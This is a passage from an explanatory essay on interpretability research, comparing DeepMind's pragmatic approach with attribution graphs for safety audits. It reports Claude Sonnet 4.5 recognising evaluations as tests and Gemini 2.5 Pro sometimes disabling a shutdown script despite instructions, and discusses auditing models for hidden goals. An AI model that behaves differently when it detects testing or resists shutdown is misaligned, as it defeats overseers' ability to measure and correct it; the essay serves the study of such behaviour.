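Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the opposing case in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. It recommended choosing a measurable task related to safety and first trying the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probes and steering.

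One of their examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. Subtracting a steering vector for this awareness raised the measured rate to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple vector, despite years of work on them. DeepMind's team had also expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the Sonnet case to make the same argument. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

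In their second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Neither step involved examining the model's internals.

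Written reasoning can be false, as it was for the cosine, but the team did not rely on it alone. Changing the prompt tested the explanation, much as changing the user's hint did in the cosine problem. This kind of test works whether or not the model describes itself honestly, but it requires a good guess about what to change.

DeepMind's evidence mostly concerns sparse autoencoders, and none of its comparisons includes an attribution graph. The team recommends that researchers who already have cross-layer transcoders treat graphs as a standard tool, and it accepts that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their findings surprised them, but that they did not register their predictions in advance or run a blinded comparison. They report that, when the method works, an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanism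 in a graph within ten minutes. Their report does not show how often a researcher with only prompts and probes would have found the same mechanism in the same time.

DeepMind's team points to a kind of test that could settle how much attribution graphs add to a safety investigation. In the hidden-goal project, researchers tried to discover a model's goal without being told it. A similar test could give some researchers attribution graphs and others only tools that need fewer resources.

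*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) rejects the standard itself. It argues that interpretability carries extra burdens that competing methods don't, so the work that survives is whatever improved a score, whether or not anyone understood the model better. It also warns that tools which describe activations in words can report thoughts the model never had. That concern would also apply to activation oracles, and is a reason to check their answers against a graph or an intervention. DeepMind's team concedes that some researchers should keep doing open-ended work, but thinks the field currently has too much of it.

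### What a graph can support in an audit

An untested attribution graph gives an auditor a hypothesis about the mechanism behind a model's response to one prompt. If the graph's predictions hold up under intervention, it is good evidence for that mechanism on that prompt. To estimate how often the model behaves this way, the auditor still needs to test many prompts, usually by examining behaviour or features that can be monitored with little compute.

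Finding no problems is much weaker evidence than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss an important safety-relevant computation, and say that finding no problems should only modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. For example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that graphs would expose such a goal 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the graphs show nothing, the probability falls only to about 7%.
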